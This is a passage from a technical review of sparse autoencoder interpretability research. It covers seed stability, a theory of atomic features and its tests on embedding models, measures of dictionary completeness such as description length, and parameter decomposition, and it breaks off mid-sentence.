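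| Version | Similarity, artificial data | Overlap, artificial data | Similarity, Pythia | Overlap, Pythia | Error, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| With negative strengths | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
| With overlap penalty added | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
| With five-step encoder added | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.148 |

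On the artificial data, the full method makes runs almost identical. On Pythia, it has the lowest error but is slightly less stable than the original TopK SAE. Allowing negative strengths improves stability most on Pythia, raising the number of active latents that two runs share from about 23 of 40 to about 31. Nelson and colleagues attribute the full method's remaining instability to optimisation, since its encoder is expressive enough.

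The TopK result on artificial data also qualifies the 0.97 from Song and colleagues, because the similarity was only 0.61 even though the dictionary had as many latents as true features. But the features could have negative strengths, so a TopK SAE would have needed up to twice as many latents to represent them all.

### Whether the remedies reduce the dependence on size

A method reduces the dependence on size if it makes dictionaries of different sizes more consistent on the concepts that both are large enough to represent. Agreement between seeds at one size isn't evidence of this. The pooled dictionaries all had 16,384 latents, the identifiable SAEs had 4,096, and the distilled ones had about 65,000. Overlap between seeds falls as ordinary dictionaries grow, so the gains from these methods may also shrink at larger sizes.

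The evidence for making completeness scores less dependent on dictionary size is best for Matryoshka SAEs, because the SAEBench results cover several sizes. But the scores then depend partly on the sizes of the groups and the weight of each group's error. With tied weights, they depend partly on L0, and with pooling, they depend partly on the number of runs and the similarity at which two latents count as duplicates. These settings may be easier to justify than an arbitrary dictionary size, but a researcher still has to choose them without knowing the true features.

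A direct test would be to train Matryoshka SAEs of several total sizes from different seeds, with a fixed number of latents in the early groups, and check whether the same general latents appear in those groups every time. Nesting only guarantees that the larger set of latents contains the smaller one within a single run, so another run may produce a different small set.

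## The theory that atomic features exist, and its tests

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that a network can have a canonical set of features, even though splitting, absorption and differences between seeds all look like evidence against one. In their theory, a network has a fixed list of atomic features, or atoms. A dictionary too small to hold them all should find the most common atoms, and a larger dictionary should find the same ones and more. If this is right, completeness scores that rise with dictionary size do so because larger dictionaries find more of the atoms on the list.

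### The postulate

The theory uses the same sum of directions as SAEs but makes it exact. Peng and colleagues postulate that a network has $M$ atoms, each with a direction $\mathbf{a}_i$ and a strength $z_i(x)$ that is never negative, such that for every text $x$ the activation is

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,\mathbf{a}_i = \mathbf{A}\,\mathbf{z}(x)$$

At most $K$ of the strengths are nonzero on any one text, and there is no error term. The directions must also be distinct enough for the strengths to be read back from the activation. Peng and colleagues express this with a condition from compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse lists from few measurements. For every list of numbers $\mathbf{v}$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries,

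$$\|\mathbf{A}\mathbf{v}\| \geq \gamma\,\|\mathbf{v}\|$$

where $\gamma$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If two different lists of strengths, each with at most $K$ nonzero entries, produced the same activation, their difference would have at most $2K$ nonzero entries and $\mathbf{A}$ would turn it into zero. The condition forbids that.

The three arrows in the first section, spaced 120° apart, meet this condition for $K = 1$, with $\gamma$ at about 0.71. They fail it for $K = 2$ because they add up to zero. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a very large number of random directions can meet the condition as long as $K$ is small.

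Whether networks are like this is an open question. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) offers one reason to think they are. Its argument starts from a proof that classifiers recover the hidden features of their data up to a linear transformation. Sparse coding could then separate those features. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* treats the linear model as a vague hypothesis whose strongest versions are probably false. Peng and colleagues postulate that atoms exist and derive what would follow. They note that some readers may find the conclusions strong enough to count against the postulate.

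### Why the list would be unique

Uniqueness results for sparse dictionaries go back to at least 2006, and Song and colleagues' conditions for TopK SAEs are of the same type. These conditions guarantee uniqueness only among dictionaries with exactly $M$ directions and $K$ active at a time. A researcher training an SAE knows neither number, so a result that also ruled out dictionaries of other sizes would be more useful.

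That is what Peng and colleagues do in their Theorem 1. Take a rival dictionary of $M'$ latents, at most $K'$ of them active at once, that meets the same kind of distinctness condition and rebuilds every activation exactly. If the atoms occur in rich enough combinations, then

$$K' \geq K, \qquad\text{and}\qquad M' < M \;\Rightarrow\; K' \geq 2K$$

So no exact dictionary gives shorter descriptions than the atoms, and any smaller exact dictionary must use at least twice as many latents on some text. An exact dictionary with $M' = M$ and $K' = K$ is the atomic dictionary.

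Peng and colleagues illustrate the idea with someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk from their window every day. A single word, "sidewalktree", would shorten the daily description. But to describe a tree on its own, the person would need a second word, "nosidewalk", to cancel the sidewalk. That vocabulary is the same size as one made up of "tree" and "sidewalk", but it needs longer descriptions.

The proof links each atom to the rival latents needed to rebuild it. If the rival always uses fewer than $2K$ latents, every group of atoms turns out to be linked to at least as many latents as there are atoms in the group. A classical result called Hall's theorem then gives each atom a latent of its own, so the rival can't be smaller. For almost every choice of directions, an even stronger bound holds when the rival still has more latents than the space has dimensions:

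$$K' \geq 1 + (d-1)\,\frac{M-M'}{M}$$

When the number of dimensions $d$ is 3,072, a dictionary 10% smaller than the atomic one would need more than 300 active latents on some text to stay exact.

The coloured shapes don't contradict this, although nine object latents rebuild every object with one active latent and the six attributes need two. The example isn't rich in the required sense. Richness requires every set of $K$ atoms to occur together, at strengths so varied that no finite number of lower-dimensional slices contains them all. In the example, red never occurs with blue, and every attribute always has the same strength. If "blue" could be strong while "square" was weak, one fixed "blue square" direction could no longer rebuild every blue square.

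No finite collection of texts literally meets that requirement when $K$ is 2 or more, because finitely many activations lie on finitely many lines. The memorised dictionary described earlier, with one latent per activation, can therefore beat the atoms on any real dataset. The distinctness condition limits such memorisation by capping the cosine similarity of any two directions at $1-\gamma^2$, a cap that SAE training lacks. This excludes the very fine splitting that Dorrell's theory allows in the widest dictionaries.

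Theorem 1 also doesn't cover dictionaries that have more than $M$ latents and use $K$ or more at a time. Such a dictionary could contain every atom plus some redundant combinations, and a researcher who doesn't know $M$ couldn't tell that it did.

The mathematics is probably sound. Peng and colleagues proved restricted versions of their theorems, used AI to prove the final ones, and published proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. It is uncertain whether real networks satisfy the theorems' assumptions.

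### The recovery principle

Practical dictionaries are presumably much smaller than $M$, so the theory needs a claim about undersized ones. Let $p_i$ be the share of texts on which atom $i$ is active, and rank the atoms from most to least common. The total frequency of the atoms beyond the $m$-th is

$$T(m) = \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_{(j)}$$

where $p_{(j)}$ is the frequency of the atom ranked $j$. Take a dictionary with $m$ latents and at most $K$ active, whose squared error is within a constant factor of the best possible. Peng and colleagues prove that it recovers atom $i$ whenever

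$$p_i \geq C\,T(m)$$

for a constant $C$ that doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. "Recovers" means that one latent points in nearly the atom's direction and fires on nearly the same texts. They call this the recovery principle.

This is because a dictionary that keeps the $m$ most common atoms has an average squared error of at most $K\,T(m)$, so any near-optimal dictionary must also have a small error. Badly distorting an atom that is much more common than all the missing atoms combined would produce a larger error than that.

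The proof gets from accurate reconstruction to individual atoms by looking at which sets of latents the dictionary uses. Suppose $K$ is 2, and the dictionary accurately reconstructs texts about tennis in England at every mix of the "tennis" and "England" strengths. Peng and colleagues show that some pair of latents must then span nearly the same plane as those two atoms. Another pair must do the same for "tennis" and "France". The two planes meet along the "tennis" direction, so the pairs must share a latent that points along "tennis".

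The theorem assumes that whenever one atom is present, any other given atom is absent with at least some fixed probability. If thunder and lightning always appeared together in the training text, no method could separate them.

With a power law, we can see how far the guarantee reaches. If $p_i$ is proportional to $i^{-2}$, then $T(m)$ is roughly proportional to $1/m$, and the condition becomes

$$i \leq \sqrt{m/C}$$

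The number of atoms guaranteed to be on the list grows as the square root of the dictionary size. Ignoring the constant factor, the guarantee covers 64 atoms for 4,096 latents and 362 for 131,072, so making the dictionary 32 times larger guarantees fewer than six times as many atoms.

Including the constant $C$ makes the guarantee much weaker. In the published proof, $C$ is larger than $32K(8K)^{K-1}$, which exceeds $10^{77}$ for $K = 32$. With this power law, the proof therefore guarantees no atoms for any undersized dictionary that anyone could train. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is weak and think a much better one is possible. For now, the theorem explains why dictionaries might share their most common latents but doesn't predict how many they share.

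Their simulations give a better, though still rough, idea of how many latents should match across SAE sizes when the theory is true and the researcher knows $K$. They generated artificial activations from 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions, with eight atoms active at a time, and trained SAEs of six sizes that could also use eight latents at a time. For a power law with exponent 1.6, between 94% and 96% of the latents in the smaller SAEs had a match in every larger SAE, based on when they fired.

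### Why lost parents should return

Hierarchies must be treated separately because a child feature never occurs without its parent. Peng and colleagues consider families of one parent and two children, in which the parent always occurs with exactly one child. They prove a similar result about when latents fire. A dictionary of $m$ latents can hold $m/3$ complete families, and it recovers all three members of any family whose frequency is at least a constant times the total frequency of the families that don't fit.

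This seems to conflict with the earlier arguments that training separates parents from children, but the training objectives differ. Dorrell's theory and the main absorption proof by Chanin and colleagues both include a penalty on the total strength of the latents, and moving the parent's direction into the child's latent reduces that penalty. Peng and colleagues minimise only the squared error, with exactly enough active latents for all the atoms present, so using fewer latents has no benefit.

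They also let strengths vary. With parent strength $z_p$ and child strength $z_c$, the same activation can be written in many ways:

$$z_p\mathbf{a}_p + z_c\mathbf{a}_c = (z_p + \lambda z_c)\,\mathbf{a}_p + z_c\,(\mathbf{a}_c - \lambda\mathbf{a}_p)$$

When $\lambda$ is positive, the latents fire on exactly the same texts as the atoms, so the firing patterns are unique even though the directions aren't. A negative $\lambda$ gives absorption, where the parent latent's strength would be $z_p$ minus a multiple of $z_c$. This is negative whenever the child is strong enough compared with the parent. Latents can't have negative strengths, so exact absorption is impossible if children are sometimes much stronger than their parents.

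Smaller dictionaries may still split the parent. Peng and colleagues explain this with "molecules", their term for learned directions that combine several atoms. Suppose "pet", "cat" and "dog" are atoms at right angles, each with strength 1 when present:

- With one latent for the family, the best direction is mostly "pet" with some "cat" and some "dog". It fires on every pet and leaves a quarter of the squared length unexplained.
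- With two latents, the best directions are "pet and cat" and "pet and dog". Reconstruction is exact, but no latent fires on all pets.
- With three latents, each atom can have its own, and a latent for "pet" is back.

They call this mesoscale feature splitting, because the parent is missing only at intermediate sizes.

The three-latent case is less compelling than it looks because two latents already reconstruct everything in this example, with only one active at a time, so a third can't improve the reconstruction. A separate latent for the parent helps only when the parent and child strengths vary separately. If these strengths are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the two molecules leave one-eighth of the squared length unexplained, while three separate atoms leave none. But a text about a pet then needs two active latents instead of one, so the parent gets its own latent again only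 if the SAE can use enough latents at once.

The idea that SAEs learn combinations of features is older. *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* argues that an L1 penalty makes latents represent common combinations, and that training may miss some rarer features. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) adds a training penalty on latents that decompose into others, to make latents more atomic. Peng and colleagues think that ordinary SAEs would suffice if they were large and used enough latents at a time.

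### Persistence across dictionary sizes

To test the theory, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single list of numbers (3,072 for the first model and 4,096 for the second) so that a search system can find related texts. The researchers used about 90 million embeddings of questions, answers and passages, and trained TopK SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents.

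The theory predicts that many latents in a small dictionary will have a match in every larger one. Peng and colleagues paired latents one to one and counted a pair as a match if the cosine similarity between their directions was at least 0.7. In the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 72.6% of latents for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger dictionaries. When they compared latents by the correlation between their activations instead, the shares were 59.7% and 66.4%.

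Random directions in these spaces have a similarity of about 0.02, so chance can't explain this. The number of persistent latents is also far above the square root of the dictionary size. For Gemini, a dictionary of 4,096 latents has 2,974 persistent ones, while the square root is 64. From 512 to 32,768 latents, the number of persistent latents grows about 52-fold, from 303 to 15,881, while the square root grows eightfold. Part of that growth occurs because latents in a bigger dictionary have fewer dictionaries above them to match. The dictionary of 32,768 has only two above it, and the one of 512 has eight.

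Peng and colleagues also tested what happens when the number of active latents is the same at every size. In the main experiment, $k$ rose from 32 in the four smallest dictionaries to 128 in the two largest. They retrained three of the smaller ones with $k$ at 128, and for Gemini they also retrained them from a different seed:

| Latents | Main $k$ | Gemini, persistent | Gemini, persistent at $k=128$ | Nemotron, persistent | Nemotron, persistent at $k=128$ | Gemini, shared with another seed |
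|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 59.2% | 43.2% | 50.6% | 41.0% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 72.6% | 58.7% | 69.4% | 63.6% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 48.5% | 39.3% | 38.9% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

Persistence fell in five of the six comparisons, by up to 16 percentage points, but stayed substantial. The theorem assumes the same $k$ at every size, so the lower figures are arguably the fairer test of it. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that small dictionaries do best at a lower L0.

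At 32,768 latents, only 54.5% of Gemini's latents recur in a second dictionary of the same size trained from a different seed, and 48.5% recur in both larger dictionaries. Most of the instability therefore appears even when dictionary size doesn't change. This supports Peng and colleagues' claim that growing a dictionary doesn't simply break up its old latents. It also means that nearly half of the latents at this size may be products of a single run.

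The theory can explain these too, because its condition for recovery depends on frequency. Rarer latents should therefore be less stable, and they were. In dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one in 80% to 92% of cases. But a theory without atomic features could also predict this, because common latents have more training examples and a greater effect on the error.

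### What a similarity of 0.7 allows

Two latents with a cosine similarity of 0.7 share only about half of their squared length, so a match doesn't show that they represent the same concept. In the pet example, the single family latent has a similarity of 0.82 with the "pet" atom and 0.87 with the "pet and cat" molecule. A small dictionary with the family latent would therefore count as matching a larger one that had split it, even though no latent in the larger dictionary fires on all pets.

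Matching latents by their firing patterns is a better safeguard, but not a complete one. If a rare latent fires on only a share $s$ of another's cases, always at the same strength, the correlation between them is about $\sqrt{s}$. A correlation of 0.7 therefore requires only 49% of the cases, so a latent that no longer fires on half of its concept's cases could still pass.

Peng and colleagues also used a stricter rule, which counts a pair only if neither latent has another possible partner above 0.7. This rule would reject the pet family, since both molecules resemble the original latent. It hardly changed their comparisons between training datasets, which suggests that ambiguous matches are uncommon there. Neither rule can distinguish an atom from a molecule whose features almost always occur together, because such a molecule will also persist across dictionary sizes and datasets.

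Evidence from outside the persistence test doesn't resolve this. Peng and colleagues took the "transform" latent from a 4,096-latent dictionary and rebuilt its direction using latents from the 131,072-latent dictionary. The largest components were latents for the word "transform", the Transformers films and toys, the general idea of change, electrical transformers, and matrix operations. Seventeen latents explained 95% of the direction's squared length, whereas 17 chosen the same way from random directions would explain about 13%.

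The result fits the view that larger dictionaries split composite latents into atomic ones. But Leask and colleagues rebuilt a large dictionary's latents from a much smaller set and concluded that the large dictionary's latents were the composite ones. Each experiment assumes from the start that one dictionary is the basic one. Broad directions can be sums of narrow ones, and vice versa, so showing that one set decomposes into the other doesn't establish which is atomic.

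### Different data and different models

If dictionaries find the most common atoms in their training data, two dictionaries trained on different texts should share the atoms that are common in both. Peng and colleagues trained 16,384-latent SAEs on the full collection and on four subsets, including one of datasets that use Wikipedia and one of datasets that don't. Between 26% and 59% of latents matched across pairs of dictionaries.

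For comparison, principal component analysis finds the directions along which data vary most. At most 15% of principal components matched between datasets, with a median of 1%. This shows that the overlap doesn't arise automatically because the datasets are similar. But principal components are an easy baseline to beat, because they must be at right angles to each other and depend on the data's overall variation. A harder baseline would be a method that also finds stable clusters in text but doesn't assume that activations are sums of atoms.

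The same reasoning suggests the stronger idea that different models share one list of atoms and differ only in the directions they assign to them. Peng and colleagues compared when the latents of the two 131,072-latent dictionaries fired on the same texts. About 11,000 pairs (8% of each dictionary) had a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 (21%) had at least 0.5. Shared latents include "trade tariffs and protectionism" and "trigonometric half-angle identities". This is considerable overlap for two separately trained models, but most latents had no match even at the lower threshold, and the matched share generally fell as dictionaries grew. The low overlap doesn't refute the basic theory, because a set of atoms can be canonical for one network without being canonical for another.

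### Hierarchies and the letter "a"

The most surprising prediction is that large dictionaries recover parent and child concepts together. Peng and colleagues tested this on three hierarchies whose correct categories are known: English words by first letter and first two letters, cities by continent and country, and species by taxonomic group from kingdom down to genus. For each category, they chose the best single latent on half of the data and measured its F1 on the other half. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average F1 was highest at either 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

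In the city test, no dictionary could reliably detect the continent from a city's name alone, so Peng and colleagues embedded questions such as "what continent is Paris in". A latent found this way may depend on the question as well as the city. A comparison with near-random dictionaries would help interpret the results, because Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

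The prefix "a" shows the predicted loss and return most clearly. The table gives the share of words with each two-letter beginning on which the Gemini dictionaries' best "a" latent fired:

| Latents | $k$ | "ah" words | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

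At 2,048 latents, the dictionary now has separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", each of which also contains part of the "a" direction. The "a" latent no longer fires on most of those words, which Chanin and colleagues call absorption. At 131,072 latents, the "a" latent fires on nearly all of them again, and there are still separate latents for the two-letter beginnings. Peng and colleagues found the same U-shaped pattern for some other letters.

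But $k$ also quadrupled between the middle row and the last. When Peng and colleagues used a $k$ of 128 for the smaller dictionaries too, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may mainly result from allowing too few active latents. This is good evidence that sparsity matters, and it weakens the evidence for mesoscale splitting, because the return of "a" may have had little to do with dictionary size.

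The theory could also explain why SAEBench found that absorption kept rising in Gemma Scope dictionaries up to a million latents. Those dictionaries may have had too few active latents for their parents to return. Peng and colleagues say the same about Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, where latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio lie close to the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. They think these latents are molecules that share an atom for the area. Consistent with this, the median similarity between the directions of the Gemini latents for "a" prefixes fell from 0.14 at 32,768 latents to 0.01 at 131,072, though $k$ also doubled.

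The theory becomes hard to refute if any splitting in a large dictionary counts as proof that $k$ was too low. To avoid this, researchers need an estimate of $K$ that doesn't depend on whether splitting occurs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's overlap test might provide one. It suggested an L0 of at least about 200 for one-token activations in Gemma 2 2B. A researcher could fix $k$ at such a value in advance and check whether absorption falls as the dictionary grows.

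The same experiment could test the postulate's claim that activations contain only atoms. Engels and colleagues found a nonlinear error that hardly shrank in some layers as dictionaries grew at a fixed L0. An SAE with $k$ below $K$ would also have an error that extra latents can't remove. If the theory is right, the error should shrink towards zero as both $k$ and the dictionary grow. If it doesn't, either training is failing or the activations aren't sparse sums.

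Peng and colleagues also looked for hierarchies without a list of known concepts. In the 131,072-latent Gemini dictionary, they counted 114,762 pairs in which a broader latent fires in at least about 70% of the cases where a narrower one does. "Music", "Jazz" and "John Coltrane" form one chain of such pairs. Many broader latents therefore coexist with narrower ones in a large TopK dictionary, though some may still miss a quarter of a narrower latent's cases.

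### From embedding models to text generators

Most of the evidence for splitting and absorption comes from models that generate text, where SAEs take an activation for each token in a middle layer as input. Peng and colleagues tested only embedding models, which produce one activation per text, and suggest testing the activations inside text-generating models next. Their training texts also came from the datasets used to fine-tune the Nemotron model, so its representations of those texts may be unusually orderly.

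Some evidence suggests that the results will carry over at least partly. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* reports that larger SAEs contain a mix of familiar and new latents for Pythia-410m as well as GPT-2, as the recovery principle predicts. Less encouragingly, Ghosh and colleagues found low overlap between Gemma 2 2B dictionaries trained on different amounts of text, though their matching rule was stricter and undertraining may explain part of the gap.

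No independent replication or published reply seems to have appeared by early October 2026. An earlier version, *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, also used two embedding models. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a different theory, with atoms defined by a corrected measure of similarity and a separate uniqueness proof. Each proof establishes uniqueness only under its own definition, so the two theories could give different lists of atoms for the same network.

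### How strong the case is

The persistence results are the best evidence so far that sparse dictionaries converge on something. They show that a larger dictionary does not always replace broad latents with narrower ones. In the embedding models, larger dictionaries had about as many common latents as smaller ones and a longer tail of rare ones, whereas an ordinary clustering method produced ever smaller clusters.

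The evidence that this "something" is a list of atoms is weaker. The theory predicts "many" shared latents but gives no number, and far fewer than 70% would have satisfied its guarantee. Persistence is also lower in real dictionaries than in the simulations, where atoms exist by construction. Between 60% and 66% of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionaries persisted, judged by firing pattern at a correlation threshold of 0.7, compared with over 90% in the simulations at a stricter threshold of 0.8. This gap doesn't refute the theory, because the simulated dictionaries were much closer in size to the full list of atoms, but it leaves room for a mixed view in which a network has many stable, common features and a large remainder with no unique decomposition.

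Curved features are one possible source of such a remainder. Peng and colleagues argue that curves are compatible with atoms, and show that the activations of twelve month-related latents reproduce the ring formed by the 366 days of the year. This shows that a few latents can describe a curve, but not that twelve is the right number or that the network's own units are months.

Even if the theory is entirely correct, the denominator for a completeness score, $M$, is still unknown. Peng and colleagues found that the number of persistent latents was still rising at the largest sizes they could check. Suppose atoms follow the power law with exponent 2, and a dictionary perfectly recovers the 4,096 most common ones. Those atoms account for more than 99.98% of the times any atom is active, whether there are 5,000 atoms in total or 5 million. But the dictionary would contain 82% of the atoms in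 the first case and 0.08% in the second.

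## Measuring completeness without an agreed concept list

Researchers need a definition of "complete" that doesn't depend on knowing how many features a network has. They could judge a dictionary by how useful it is for a task, by comparing networks, by how long its descriptions are, or by how well its parts match the network's own computation. Some researchers doubt that features are the right thing to count.

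### Choosing the size for a task

Leask and colleagues concluded that the choice of dictionary size is subjective and advised trying several sizes to see which suits the task. A dictionary is then complete if it has what the task requires. For example, a dictionary used to detect French text needs a good French latent, but it doesn't need to cover every chemical element.

Probing detects a concept, unlearning removes it, and steering strengthens or weakens it. All three usually start from a concept the researcher can name, so the researcher can collect labelled examples and use them to compare dictionary sizes. The final score needs fresh examples, because the dictionary that scores best out of eight on one test set will tend to look better than it is. The same labels can also train a probe on the raw activations, which may work better than any latent.

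Trial and error can't identify the best dictionary size when the aim is to find concepts nobody has thought of, such as a hidden goal in a new model, because there are no labels for comparing sizes. A size chosen for another task is a poor substitute, since the effect of size in the GPT-2 tests varied by dataset. There may also be no size that suits every unknown concept, because rare concepts need large dictionaries to get their own latents, while latents for general concepts may become less reliable as dictionaries grow.

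Researchers can still measure how well a search finds concepts by testing it against a secret list. A colleague chooses 50 concepts that probes can detect in the model and doesn't reveal them to the people searching the dictionary. If the searchers find 40, the search detects about 80% of such concepts, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%. Other researchers can check this figure, but it applies only to the kinds of concept the colleague thought of, and a hidden goal in the model may be of a different kind.

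### Comparing networks under the same settings

Bereska and colleagues accept that their count of effective features depends on the SAE's settings, but argue that comparisons between networks are still valid if the settings are identical. They used such comparisons to study adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it. With four latents per neuron and a penalty coefficient of 0.1, adversarial training as much as doubled the count on two-class image tasks and reduced it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks, and these claims rely only on the ratio between two counts.

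Across 100 toy networks that each compress 20 features into five neurons, the count had a correlation of 0.94 with a reference value calculated from the networks' weights. This supports using the count to compare similar networks. But the toy networks differed mainly in how often their features were present, so there was little to make their features split at different rates.

Even when two networks are measured with the same settings, the one with the higher feature count can change with dictionary size if their features split at different rates. Suppose network A has 100 equally active features that never split, and network B has 60 that each split into two equal halves in a larger dictionary. The small dictionaries give counts of 100 for A and 60 for B, while the large ones give 100 and 120.

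More generally, the comparison is independent of dictionary size only if both counts grow by the same factor. If the count for A grows as $M^a$ and the count for B as $M^b$, where $M$ is the dictionary size, then

$$\frac{F_A(M)}{F_B(M)} \propto M^{a-b}$$

With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.3$, making the dictionaries 16 times larger divides this ratio by 1.74. If A's count was 50% higher than B's, it ends up 14% lower. A comparison therefore needs to cover more than one dictionary size, especially if the networks differ in architecture or training objective.

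The meaning of "identical settings" is also unclear. If all of one network's activations are twice as large as another's, its squared errors are four times as large but its L1 penalty only doubles. The same penalty coefficient is therefore half as strong relative to the error, which allows more splitting. Researchers can avoid this by rescaling the activations first or by matching L0 instead of the coefficient.

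Bereska and colleagues suggest that future counts could treat latents that always fire together as pieces of one feature. This would remove some spurious features from the count, but not those from the split in base64, where the latents for letters and digits fire on different tokens.

### Choosing the shortest description

A dictionary can also be judged as a method of compression. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine sending a network's activations to a friend. The sender transmits the dictionary's directions once, then says which latents fire on each input and how strongly. The best dictionary is the one that needs the fewest bits while keeping the error below a chosen tolerance. For the part sent with each input, they give an approximate upper bound:

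$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 M)$$

$B$ is the number of bits for each strength, and $\log_2 M$ is the number needed to pick one latent out of $M$.

A larger version of the coloured-shapes example shows how description length can penalise dictionaries that are too small or too large. Take 30 colours and 30 shapes, all with strength 1, in a layer of 20 neurons. Every input is one coloured shape, all 900 are equally common, and each number in a direction takes 7 bits. The latents for colours, shapes and objects need no bits for their strengths, because these never vary. With only 20 latents, one for each neuron, every input needs 20 strengths of 7 bits each. All three dictionaries reconstruct every input accurately:

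| Dictionary | Bits per input | Bits for directions | Total for 10,000 inputs | Total for 100,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 neuron latents | 140 | 2,800 | 1,402,800 | 14,002,800 |
| 60 colour and shape latents | 11.8 | 8,400 | 126,500 | 1,189,800 |
| 900 object latents | 9.8 | 126,000 | 224,100 | 1,107,400 |

The 60 colour and shape latents give the shortest description of 10,000 inputs, but the 900 object latents give the shortest description of 100,000, because the bits needed to specify their directions are spread over more inputs. The preferred units for the same network therefore depend on the number of inputs the researcher uses.

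They also depend on the code used to send the latents. The table assumes that the sender picks each of the two latents from all 60. If the code uses the fact that every input has one colour and one shape, the sender can pick each from a list of 30. The message length then falls from 11.8 to 9.8 bits, the same as for the objects, and the colour and shape latents give the shorter total description for any amount of data.

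Ayonrinde and colleagues compared SAEs with the same reconstruction error on images of handwritten digits. The shortest description came from a dictionary of intermediate size, whose latents resembled pen strokes. Smaller dictionaries had latents for fragments of digits, and larger ones had latents that resembled whole digits from the dataset. This is encouraging because pen strokes are a natural unit for handwriting, but it is harder to tell what the natural units of a language model would be.

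Ayonrinde and colleagues also estimated description lengths for GPT-2. A typical SAE with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65 needs 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for the raw activations. They give 13,993 bits for a dictionary with a latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, but they seem to have multiplied two terms that their formula adds. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits, which is still more than the SAE needs, but by a much smaller margin.

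The comparison also leaves out the bits needed to store the directions, on the grounds that this storage doesn't grow with the amount of data. It does grow if the dictionary memorises its data. A dictionary with one latent for each of 300 million tokens needs only about 35 bits per token to specify which latent fires and how strongly, far fewer than the SAE's 1,405. Storing its directions adds 5,376 bits per token, for a total of about 5,411, while the ordinary SAE's directions add less than half a bit per token. The comparison therefore has to include the directions to rule out memorisation.

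Description length can also show when splitting is worthwhile. Suppose "blue" and "square" are each present in 10% of inputs. One dictionary has a latent for each. The other has latents for "blue square", "blue but not square" and "square but not blue", so its L0 is always lower because a blue square activates one latent instead of two. If the concepts are independent, describing which latents fire takes 0.94 bits per input with two latents and 0.95 with three, so splitting isn't worthwhile. If half of all blue things are square, it still takes 0.94 bits with two latents but only 0.86 with three, so splitting is worthwhile.

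When concepts form a hierarchy, coding each latent separately would favour absorption, while a code that uses the hierarchy would discourage it. If 20% of inputs mention an animal and 5% a bird, separate codes for "animal" and "bird" take 1.01 bits per input. Turning the animal latent off for birds, as in absorption, lowers this to 0.90. But a code that records whether "bird" is on only when "animal" is on takes 0.88 bits and keeps the animal latent on for birds.

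The researcher also has to choose the error tolerance. With 7 bits per strength, the formula gives 584 bits per token for the smallest of Leask and colleagues' eight GPT-2 dictionaries and 1,035 for the largest, and the length rises with every doubling in dictionary size. The smallest dictionary that meets the tolerance therefore always gives the shortest description. A tolerance of 3 for the squared error selects 768 latents, a tolerance of 2 selects 3,072, and a tolerance of 1.25 selects 49,152. A full search would also vary L0 at each size, but the result would still depend on the tolerance.

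### Finding units in the weights

Parameter decomposition looks for units in a network's weights instead of its activations. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training encodes mechanisms in the weights, it is natural to look for them there. The first method of this kind, from *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), divides the weights into components that add up to the original network, with only a few used on any input. It also applies the idea of compression to weights by looking for a short description of the mechanisms used on each input.

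Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a complete small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as a sum:

$$\mathbf{W} = \boldsymbol{\Delta} + \sum_c \mathbf{u}_c\mathbf{v}_c^\top$$

Each term in the sum is a subcomponent, which measures how far the incoming activation extends along $\mathbf{v}_c$ and writes that amount along $\mathbf{u}_c$. The small remainder, $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$, is what the subcomponents leave out.

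A second network estimates how necessary each subcomponent is on each token, from 0 to 1. If the value is 0, removing any part of the subcomponent should leave the model's output unchanged, no matter which other unnecessary subcomponents are also removed. Training tests this with random removals and with removals optimised to do as much damage as possible.

This rules out some kinds of splitting. Suppose a subcomponent writes one unit along some direction on all base64 text, and a decomposition replaces it with two copies, one marked as necessary for letters and the other for digits. On a letter, the test could turn on any fraction of the digit copy, so the output could be anywhere between one and two units, and the decomposition would fail.

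Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions with half, one, two and four times the 38,912 subcomponents available in their main one. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, with about the same sparsity and reconstruction. By contrast, transcoders trained on the same model used nearly all their latents, whether they had 4,000 or 32,000. This is strong evidence that the number of available subcomponents doesn't determine how many the decomposition uses, at least for this model.

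Bushnaq and colleagues go further and say that the method avoids splitting in principle. Their argument covers copies that read only the directions the original subcomponent reads, but other splits can pass the test. Let $\mathbf{b}$, $\mathbf{l}$ and $\mathbf{g}$ be directions at right angles for base64, letters in base64 and digits in base64. A subcomponent that reads $\mathbf{b}$ can be replaced by two that read

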